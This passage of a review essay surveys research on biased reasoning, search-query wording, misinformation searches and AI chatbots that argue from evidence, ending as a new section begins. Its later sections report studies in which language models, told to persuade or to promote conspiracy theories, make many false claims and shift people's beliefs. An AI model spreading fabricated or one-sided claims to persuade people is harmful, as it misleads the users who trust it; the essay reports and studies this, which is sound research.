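| Forecasting reoffending | 61% | No significant difference | Significantly less likely |

People's attitudes to AI made no difference to how they read tables with neutral labels, about parking permits or cars. The same person could evidently read a table differently once she knew that one row was about AI.

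Wanting stricter regulation had much less effect. It made no significant difference to how people read the parking permit results, and Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about a slight effect for cars. For forecasts of reoffending, people whose views on regulation contradicted the right answer were up to 15 percentage points less likely to find it, but holding views that agreed with the right answer did not make people more likely to find it.

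Hemesath and Tepe suggest that forecasting crime may be different because it raises political questions about justice and public safety, but they could not check this because they did not measure opinions about crime or trust in the courts. The one-sided pattern for regulation may also depend on the wording of a single question. The researchers had planned to combine several questions about regulation, but the answers were barely related, so they used only one. When they instead used a question about whether individuals should judge the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves, the effect on the reoffending table was stronger and appeared in both directions.

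### Misreading or guessing

The 52% success rate for parking permits suggests that many people guessed. Suppose that only 4% of participants worked out the percentages and everyone else guessed at random. Then 4% plus half of the remaining 96% would be right, which makes 52%. Now suppose that the guessers choose the answer they find more plausible, and that those who like AI say it did better seven times in ten. Among people who like AI, 71% would then be right when AI did better and 33% when it did worse. Those figures are 19 points above and below 52%, close to what Hemesath and Tepe found, even though nobody in this example misread the table.

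The real participants were surely more varied. Some probably calculated, and others compared the largest numbers and were confidently wrong. More people, 66%, answered correctly about cars, but by the same arithmetic up to two thirds could still have been guessing. The introduction to that table drew attention to the safety-critical incidents, and comparing only those gives the right answer. The introduction to the reoffending table likewise stressed the forecasts that had gone wrong. These hints may be why people did better on both tables than on the one about parking permits, which had no hint.

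If people were guessing, their attitudes could reasonably have influenced their answers. The attitude questions covered whether AI improves performance and whether it makes errors, which are partly factual beliefs. Someone who cannot work out the table but thinks that AI makes many errors has some grounds for guessing that the AI system did worse. The neutral labels cannot rule this out, because they remove the influence of prior beliefs about AI as well as the wish for a particular answer. Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge a related Bayesian explanation, and suggest attributing the same table to an independent scientific body or to a partisan think tank, which would show how much people's answers depend on trust in the source.

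The 20-point effects also apply to people with strong attitudes. Someone with mixed feelings about AI would show a smaller bias, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 9 points Stagnaro and colleagues found for the average partisan.

Governments often run pilot projects and publish the results, hoping to reassure sceptics. Hemesath and Tepe conclude that such results will not be enough to win over people with firm views on AI. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that many of those people will misinterpret a table of raw counts. The researchers did not ask whether anyone's opinion of AI had changed afterwards, so they cannot say how sceptics respond when they do understand that a system performed well.

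### Whether careful thinking divides people

Even if numeracy does not make people misread tables, knowledge might still make their views diverge over a lifetime of reading and argument. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for this effect in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They measured knowledge by level of education, whether people had studied science, and scores on a science quiz.

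Liberals and conservatives who were better educated or knew more science disagreed more about government funding for stem cell research and about human evolution, on all three measures of education and knowledge. The political gap also widened on at least two of the measures for the Big Bang and for climate change, though the climate analysis included only 141 people. The gap did not widen on any measure for GM food or nanotechnology, where political views had little to do with opinion in the first place.

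People who know more are evidently more divided only where an issue has already become political or religious, and Kahan and colleagues also regard such issues as the exception. Americans do not split along party lines over antibiotics or the radiation from mobile phones, and on these subjects people who understand more science usually have more accurate beliefs.

Drummond and Fischhoff offer two explanations for the wider gaps. Educated people may be better at finding arguments for what they want to believe, as Kahan and colleagues think. Or education may make people more confident, whether or not they know much about the issue, and confident people take more extreme positions. The second explanation fits an earlier finding of the same widening among people who only thought they knew a lot about science. Educated people may also follow politics more closely and so know better what their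 own side thinks. A survey that questions people only once cannot distinguish between these possibilities or show that education causes the division.

According to Gustafsson and colleagues, the psychologists Pennycook and Rand (2019) attribute people's mistakes to too little thought rather than to clever reasoning in support of a party. In this account, people who have the tools to understand complicated information sometimes do not use them, because they lack interest or motivation, and fall back on what they already believe.

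The experiments support lack of thought as an explanation of errors better than as an explanation of bias. Rand and other researchers found that more numerate people read tables more accurately whichever side the answer favoured. But if bias came only from a lack of thought, it should have been smaller among more numerate people, and across the five topics it was the same size as among less numerate people. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found that more numerate participants were better at telling two fictitious studies apart, but its results were inconclusive on whether numeracy affected people's tendency to favour the study that agreed with them.

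People also don't always do the arithmetic they are capable of. Gustafsson and colleagues gave British participants either the skin cream puzzle or one about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism. The most numerate participants were right 88% of the time about the cream but only 68% of the time about the prayer rooms. The least numerate did poorly on both. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that a political subject brings ready-made opinions to mind, which makes even capable people more likely to skip the arithmetic.

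If so, making the arithmetic easier should reduce the bias. In the researchers' first experiment, 974 people tried the puzzle, then saw it again with a paragraph that explained the calculation and gave the resulting percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the political bias shrank only slightly. In the second experiment, 1,004 people tried the puzzle, then saw it again with the percentages printed in the table next to the raw numbers, and the bias fell substantially. Participants in the first experiment had also seen the puzzle twice, so a second look alone probably does not explain the improvement.

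Either laziness or motivated reasoning could explain why the percentages worked. A lazy reader can take in 75% and 84% at a glance, and a motivated reader will find those figures harder to explain away than four raw numbers.

Forecasts can cause the same trouble when they leave people to fill in gaps. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants read that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of guns tended to think the higher numbers were more likely, while people less keen on guns tended to think the lower ones were. The difference shrank greatly, but did not disappear, when participants saw a simple graphic showing that the middle of the range was most likely.

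Yu and Opfer tested another visual aid, replacing the rows of the table with lines of equal length, each coloured to show what share of cases had gone each way. Participants could then compare the shares directly. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The lines helped as much with skin cream as with gun control, which suggests that they made the puzzle easier without specifically reducing political bias.

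## What people type into a search engine, and what it does to their beliefs

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave participants the evidence. Most people who want to know whether nuclear power is safe have to find it themselves, and many start with a search engine. Search engines rank pages largely by how relevant they are to the words typed, so someone who types "nuclear energy is bad" gets pages about its harms, even if she only wanted to find out whether it was bad.

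Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour or better remember information that fits what one already believes. People can end up with one-sided evidence just because of how they ask a question, even if they aren't trying to prove themselves right.

### Looking for examples that fit

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set followed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. Many decided that the numbers had to go up by two, tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, and were told each time that the set followed the rule.

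Only six students were right the first time. They had tried eight sets on average, including many that did not fit the idea they were testing. The 22 whose first answer was wrong had tried fewer than four, and most of those fit their idea. Even after hearing that their rule was wrong, students often kept testing examples of it.

Wason described this as seeking confirmation. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) gives a more innocent explanation, that people use a "positive test strategy" in which they test an idea by checking cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Such a test can still count against the idea, because the answer can turn out to be no. The strategy failed in Wason's experiment because any three numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order, so no example of the students' rule could have shown that the rule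 was wrong.

In many other situations, positive tests are the quickest way to find a mistake. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 chemicals are dangerous, and a toxicologist's rule of thumb picks out 100 chemicals, of which only 40 are dangerous. She has a 60% chance of finding an error if she tests a chemical that fits the rule, compared with about 7% (60 in 900) if she tests one that doesn't. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests have this advantage whenever what people are looking for is fairly rare and their guess covers about the right number of cases.

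A toxicologist who tests a chemical she thinks is dangerous may find that it is harmless. But someone who types "caffeine health risks" into a search engine gets a page of links about those risks, not a yes or a no. Searching for caffeine's benefits would have brought up links about those instead. Looking for evidence of what they already suspect works well for people in a laboratory, but it can mislead them on Google even when they want the truth.

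Klayman and Ha also describe a 1980 experiment that made a small change to Wason's puzzle. Researchers told participants that every set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED", where MED meant any set that broke the original rule. Participants were even less inclined to test sets they expected to fail, but they now looked for examples of both kinds, and far more of them solved the puzzle. The equivalent on a search engine would be to look up the risks and then the benefits.

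### How often people ask leading questions

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies on searching, with 9,906 participants. They call a query narrow if its wording leans towards one answer. In their first study, 768 people gave their opinions on six topics and wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study then rated which way each query leaned.

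The table gives the share of queries that were narrow and the correlation between people's beliefs and how they worded their queries. The last two columns come from later studies, in which the researchers told people what to search for.

| Topic | Narrow queries | Correlation of belief with wording | Effect of the assigned query, Google (d) | Effect of the assigned query, ChatGPT (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
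| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (as printed) |
| Future petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic effect of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Social effect of bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

People's beliefs influenced how they worded their searches, but only weakly. Opinions on nuclear energy had a correlation of 0.19 with query wording, so they accounted for less than 4% of the variation in it, and 83% of the queries did not favor either side. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among 713 other people who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

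Leung and Urminsky asked participants in four of the studies why they had chosen their search terms. Between 5% and 11% said they wanted to confirm what they already believed, and excluding them hardly changed the results. These answers are not conclusive, since in Kunda's account people do not notice their own bias, but positive testing explains the results without assuming a hidden motive.

The researchers also looked at real searches. In the weeks between the 2020 American election and Joe Biden's inauguration, the more Republican a state was, the more likely people there were to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than "Biden win" or "Biden won". The correlation was 0.53, but state averages tend to correlate more strongly than individual behaviour, so this does not mean that each voter's searches were that predictable. Of the 73 most common Google searches about caffeine, 26%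 were narrow, almost the same share as in the experiment.

### What the query does to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky measured the effect of narrow queries by assigning them to people at random. In six studies with 1,658 people in total, half searched Google for one side of a question, such as "nuclear energy is good", and half for the other, "nuclear energy is bad". All participants then gave their opinions. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

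The effect on opinions of nuclear energy was very large (d = 1.39). If opinions follow a bell curve, about 92% of people who searched for "nuclear energy is good" ended up more favourable than the average person who searched for "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups must have started with the same opinions on average, so a single page of results caused the difference.

The search terms themselves did not cause the difference. In a separate test, 251 people all saw the same page of results, but some thought it was for caffeine's benefits, some for its risks and some for both. The groups' opinions did not differ. Search results could also affect what people did. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for the risks.

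In the chatbot study, 774 people read replies that ChatGPT had given to the same narrow queries. The replies usually mentioned the other side, such as by following a list of caffeine's benefits with a warning about having too much, but the query still influenced people's opinions. For nuclear energy, the effect was about a third as large as on Google, but for crime it was larger than on Google, so chatbots are not always safer. The model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and participants could not ask it anything else.

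Two of the printed effect sizes cannot be right. The effect for caffeine with ChatGPT is printed as d = 0.1, with a p-value below 0.001. With roughly 97 people reading each reply, a d of 0.1 would give a p-value of about 0.5, and a p-value of 0.001 would require a d of nearly 0.5. A misprint is the most likely explanation.

The other error matters more because it concerns the most realistic of these experiments. In that study, 674 people picked a food or drink and typed their own query into what they thought was a new search engine. The engine ignored their wording and showed Google results for either the benefits or the risks. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the benefits rated the food 4.30 for healthiness, and people who saw the risks rated it 3.62. Leung and Urminsky report this as a d of 1.97, which would be enormous. They also report a t-statistic of 4.51, with 672 degrees of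 freedom, and for two groups of similar size these figures imply:

d ≈ 2 × 4.51 ÷ √672 ≈ 0.35

Dividing the difference of 0.68 points by 0.35 gives 1.95, so the printed 1.97 is probably the standard deviation, given by mistake. One-sided search results modestly changed people's opinions of a food they had chosen themselves.

### Second searches and broader results

Searching again may not correct for a lopsided page of results. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people search for the health effects of caffeine in their own words, and asked half of them to search a second time. The correlation between people's beliefs before and after searching was 0.73 for those who searched twice and 0.58 for those who searched once. The experiment was too small to show that a second search keeps people closer to their original beliefs, but it gave no sign that searching again helps.

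Asking people to think about their wording worked better. In another study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Some first considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite query. This cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. Lord and two colleagues had proposed much the same remedy for biased assimilation in 1984.

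The researchers had more success when they changed the search results instead of intervening with users. In one study, 770 people looked up how thinking ability changes with age, a question in the news because of criticism of President Biden's age. Some saw the results for their own query, and others saw a mixture of results favourable and unfavourable to older people. Those who saw the mixture took a more positive view of ageing (an average of 3.88, against 3.28).

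An experiment with a chatbot had much the same result. The researchers set up two versions of ChatGPT, one told to give the most relevant and accurate answer and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. The 793 participants typed their own questions about age and mental ability without knowing which version they had. The balanced version again left people more positive, by 0.58 points. It still answered the question they had asked, so a chatbot's designers could do the same by adding a line to its instructions.

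In both studies, people rated the broader answers as about equally useful and relevant. This is useful for companies that worry about annoying their users, although most people looking up a simple fact, such as a restaurant's opening hours, do not want several perspectives. Microsoft's Bing, which was assisted by GPT-4 at the time, already broadened some queries, such as by changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. But it did not do this consistently, and in a further study with 296 people, narrow queries about caffeine still influenced what they believed.

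### A search engine for genetically modified food

Leung and Urminsky mostly measured what people believed after seeing a page of results. In *Close Encounters of the Digital Kind*, Silston, Bolger and Ochsner followed 345 people from their first query to the articles they read. The researchers built a search engine for GM food and measured participants' attitudes at least a day before the search and again at the end.

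Participants first typed five queries of their own, then chose five from a menu of 33. On a scale from −5 (all five against GM food) to 5 (all five in favour), typed queries averaged −0.53 and menu choices 0.15. People's attitudes towards GM food predicted both their typed queries (a correlation of 0.24) and their menu choices (0.30). But even people who were neutral or favourable typed slightly negative queries on average.

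Silston and colleagues suggest that negative words come to mind first because most media coverage of GM food is negative. This is plausible, but the comparison with the menu does little to support it, because the menu had equal numbers of favourable, unfavourable and neutral queries, and a person choosing at random would score about zero. A supporter who types "GMO health risks" may also be checking for evidence that would change her mind, which is a sensible use of a search engine.

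The participants then saw a page of results that they believed came from their queries, but everyone got the same 23 articles (ten favourable, nine unfavourable and four neutral). They spent 35 minutes reading whichever they liked. The researchers randomly varied only which kind of article came at the top. People tended to click first on an article from the top of the page, but the order had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Attitudes moved in favour of GM food by an average of 1.35 points when favourable articles came first and 0.86 points when unfavourable ones did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The order might matter more outside the laboratory, where few people read for 35 minutes.

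The articles people chose to read were closely related to how their attitudes changed. Those who read more favourable articles moved further in favour of GM food, and afterwards chose fewer of the more expensive non-GM groceries in a shopping task. Silston and colleagues describe the articles as causing the change, but participants chose the articles themselves, so someone who was already warming to GM food may have picked favourable ones for that reason.

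In this experiment, the queries people typed were unrelated to the articles they chose. This seems to contradict Leung and Urminsky, but here the wording of a query did not change the search results. The finding is therefore consistent with narrow queries influencing people mainly through the pages they bring up.

### Searching to check the news

Media literacy courses often advise people to look up a story they doubt. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested that advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). They used popular news articles, most published only two or three days earlier. Professional fact-checkers had rated each article as true, or as false or misleading.

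In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false article. The increase was about 7 points in each of the next three experiments and 10.7 in the last. One of those middle three took place three to six months after the articles were published. In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had first called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had first called it true changed their answer to false.

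The last experiment used a browser extension to record what people typed and what Google returned. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% brought up at least one unreliable news site in the first ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the difference came from the false article itself appearing in the results, but when that article was excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

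One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of participants' searches that included the words "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable journalists do not write about engineered famines, so only unreliable pages match the phrase. Researchers call this lack of reliable pages a data void. A person who types the phrase may be trying to expose a false story, but she is doing a positive test, and Google returns pages that fit the story.

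Searching increased belief in false articles among people for whom at least one in ten results came from an unreliable news site, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues rightly warn that this comparison does not prove the results caused the increase. People chose their own search terms, and those who pasted in the headline tended to have weaker digital skills, which could also have made them easier to fool.

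Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7 points in the first experiment and 15 in the last, but only 2 to 5 in the others. Most of this increase came from true articles in little-known or low-quality outlets. So the advice to search has some value, but searching seems to make people more willing to believe a story whether or not it is true.

Searching online does not strengthen belief in every kind of misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average credibility rating for the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had not found the videos very credible to begin with, and more reliable information may have been available to them.

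### What Google shows and what people choose

Many people fear that search engines create a "filter bubble" by tailoring results to their users' politics and showing them news they are likely to agree with. To test this, Ronald Robertson and colleagues recorded what 275 people saw on Google during the 2018 American election season and what 418 people saw during the 2020 season. They compared the news sites in participants' search results with the ones participants clicked on there and the ones they visited by any route. The study appeared as the preprint *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) and then in *Nature* (2023).

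According to Northeastern University, where some of the researchers worked, participants' politics had a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them, and a more consistent relationship with which results they chose. A press summary from Nature Asia adds that unreliable news was less common in the search results than among the pages people visited, and that this gap was largest among strongly right-wing users. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* and similar work also attribute much of the imbalance in people's news to their own choices. The literature review in *Novelty in News Search* concludes that fears of filter bubbles are overstated and that search engines can widen the range of news people read.

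These findings do not entirely clear Google of blame, because the results it shows people already depend on what they typed. But if partisans often typed narrow queries, their search results should have differed more than they did. That they didn't is consistent with Leung and Urminsky's finding that beliefs only weakly influence how people word their queries.

Researchers use the term "selective exposure" for people's preference for sources that share their views, and estimates of how common it is vary with the measure. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, estimated that 17% of Americans were politically segregated in the television news they watched, but only about 4% in the news they read online. The study of online news in Europe and the United States found that a single camp, whether left, centre or right, generally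 supplied over 75% of the average participant's political news. The two findings are compatible because a person who reads only mainstream, centrist news has a narrow diet but is not segregated into a partisan audience.

Hills (2018) argues in *The Dark Side of Information Proliferation* that more information makes this sort of selection worse. People can attend to only a little of it, so the more there is, the more their preferences decide what they see. They favour information that fits their beliefs and information about dangers. In one experiment that Hills describes, a person read balanced articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and told the next person about it, who told another, and so on. People soon stopped mentioning the chemical's benefits, but they kept passing on its risks and added new ones.

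Hills and a colleague found that such chains exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power more than those of food additives. Giving people the original balanced information again did not undo the effect. If conversations and news coverage work the same way, people will have heard more about the dangers of a technology before they search for it, which might explain the negative queries about GM food. Hills is less convincing on polarisation, where the review relies partly on the capital punishment experiment.

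### When better search reduces disagreement

Narrow queries had a large effect on opinions of nuclear energy, but few people typed them, and people's beliefs only slightly influenced which way their queries leaned. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much narrow searches polarize people. If supporters and opponents of nuclear energy are equally common, 17% of queries are narrow, and the correlation with belief is 0.19, then about 12 in every 100 people type a query that leans their own way, and about 5 type one that leans the other way.

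Only those extra seven or eight people in each camp add to the disagreement. If a narrow query moves a person by half of the 1.39 standard deviations that separated the two groups on Google, one round of searching widens the gap between the camps by about 0.1 standard deviations. That is a small effect, but nobody has measured whether it builds up over years of searching.

Leung and Urminsky tested this directly with caffeine. They measured the beliefs of 751 people, asked each to write a query, and then had half search with their own query and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards among people who used their own query, and a 0.55-point difference among those who used the broad one. The broad query reduced disagreement, but most of it remained, even on a subject few people feel strongly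 about. The researchers' other studies of broader results measured how far the average opinion moved, so they show that people were open to the information, but not that opposing camps came closer together.

There is less reason to expect agreement on more divisive subjects. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 Americans a page of search results with an AI-written summary, and an AI-generated podcast on the same question. The material was balanced for some people and slanted for others. Afterwards, about 41% held the same attitude as before, 25% held it more strongly, 17% less strongly, and 17% had changed sides. Attitudes stayed the same for 46% of people who read about abortion, gun control or immigration, and for 38% of those who read about mobile phone radiation, social networks or obesity. This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to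 chance.

Better search is therefore most likely to reduce disagreement when people have no firm opinion, when their results would otherwise depend on how they worded the query, and when reliable information is available. It can do little to change the views of an opponent who would ban GM food whatever the evidence, or of a voter who clicks only the links she likes on a balanced page of results. Where only unreliable sites cover a subject, encouraging people to search can make them more confident of something false.

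A balanced page of results can also be inaccurate. Leung and Urminsky chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they acknowledge that broader results could expose some users to misinformation they would otherwise have missed. Most scientists think GM food is safe to eat, so a page that gave equal space to both views might bring supporters and opponents closer together while misleading both groups about what scientists think.

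## Conversations with AI chatbots that argue from evidence

Even an accurate and balanced page of search results cannot respond to a reader's particular reason for believing something. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave will find plenty of pages about the landing but has to look for one that explains the flag, whereas a chatbot can address it immediately.

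Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used conversations with an AI chatbot to test the pessimistic idea that people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy psychological needs, such as certainty or control, and so won't give them up in response to evidence. They suspected that earlier corrections had been too general, because believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may have quite different reasons.

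### Arguing with believers

American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, summarized the theory in one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. The rest, who knew they were talking to an AI, exchanged three rounds of messages with the model over about eight minutes. The model discussed an unrelated topic with a randomly chosen control group. For the others, the researchers gave the model each person's reasons and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them out of the theory.

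In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who argued with the model and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, respectively. The control group had also written out their theory and their reasons, so reflection alone does not explain the fall. In follow-ups with people from the first experiment after ten days and two months, belief had not risen again. Even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell about 6 points more than in the control group, though that estimate has a margin of error of more than 5 points.

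According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. However, in the first experiment, only 27% of believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three quarters still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false.

These figures come from the original version of the paper, which contained errors. In June 2026, *Science* warned readers that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the fall of about 20% and its persistence for two months still hold. Brendan Nyhan, whose early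 experiments suggested that corrections could backfire, has reproduced the result with students in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### Why the conversations work

Costello and colleagues think the conversations worked because the model answered each person's own reasons with many specific facts. But people might also have responded to the novelty of talking to a machine, to a sympathetic tone, or to hearing that they were wrong.

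The novelty of talking to an AI probably doesn't explain why these conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect persisted when participants thought the AI was human. *Just the facts* varied the main features of the conversation across eight groups, with 1,297 people in all, and the effect persisted under most of the changes.

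In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A conversation with an AI chatbot reduced their confidence in those claims more than a bare statement that the claim was incorrect. A version tailored to participants' values worked no better than one focused on information. Both versions included fact-checks of the person's claims, so the experiment doesn't show what an appeal to values would achieve on its own.

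Talking with a chatbot also reduced belief in conspiracy theories more than reading a fact sheet did in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 789 Americans who suspected a plot argued with a model, read a fact sheet, or discussed an unrelated topic with a model. Arguing with the model reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other two groups. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that this approach can counter conspiracy theories as they emerge. But everyone in the fact sheet group read the same one, so the conversation may have worked better because it was tailored or because it contained more of what people wanted to know.

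In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022), Altay and colleagues tested whether a chatbot changes opinions of GM food more than a list of the same arguments. Some participants saw replies to the most common objections all at once, and others used a simple chatbot to pick the objections that mattered to them. Both groups became much more favourable to GM food than a control group, and the people who had been most hostile changed their views the most. The researchers found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list.

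Good answers to people's objections therefore seem to matter more than the conversation that delivers them. For a technology with a few well-known objections, a thorough page of questions and answers might persuade people nearly as well as a chatbot. Conspiracy theories are harder to cover in a list because believers' reasons vary more.

### Quantity and accuracy

A much larger study of political opinion also points to the quantity of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to an AI model. The researchers used 19 models and randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions for persuading people.

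Instructing chatbots to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, which is hard to reconcile with Haidt's model. Conversations persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message, but a message that short can include only a few facts.

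Telling the model about the person beforehand added less than half a point on average, even when the information included the person's own explanation of their view. The model could still answer objections as the person raised them, so tailoring may still help. But the result suggests that Costello and colleagues were more right about the value of presenting many facts than about the value of tailoring them to the person.

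Many of these facts were wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but 62% when told to concentrate on information. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions in the study gives better evidence. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no detectable link between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion. A model made to produce more claims may include inaccurate ones because it runs out of accurate ones.

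*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations from four experiments, three of them on British policy. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned larger bonuses the more persuasive they were relative to the AI. The table shows how much agreement changed, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

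| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

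The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Because the researchers assigned this limit at random, the result is strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from writing more and faster.

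It is less certain that the claims themselves persuade people. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, but 13 averages is a small sample, and a long, dense reply may also look authoritative. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that each claim might persuade people a little, that more claims might make it more likely that one convinces them, or that people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, people could change their minds without learning much.

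Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### The same method in reverse

If people can't spot false claims during a conversation, a chatbot should be able to spread conspiracy theories as well as refute them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each chose a theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. They also allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the condition shown in the third row of the table.

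| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
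| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Most of the models moved people about as easily towards the theory as away from it. In the first two experiments, participants also thought that the misleading version made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. The exception was GPT-5.2, which, when told to promote a theory, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 16%. Belief among those participants fell by 14 points.

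Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its misleading effect by about two thirds and left its debunking effect almost unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations where it had this instruction and was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had nearly two thirds of its usual effect. On these figures, the refusals and the weaker arguments each account for roughly half of the reduction in the misleading effect.

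The remaining effect came largely from true claims. In the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and 5 in the third. A chatbot could similarly turn someone against nuclear power by listing real accidents and leaving out the deaths caused by coal, and checking each statement would not reveal the omission.

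In the study's first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Participants who had heard the argument in favour then read a warning that the model had probably used false claims, and talked to a second model that corrected those claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction came immediately and reached everyone who had been misled, advantages it would seldom have outside an experiment.

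In the last experiment, participants also wrote imaginary social media posts. Debunking the theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while promoting it made them only slightly more willing. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

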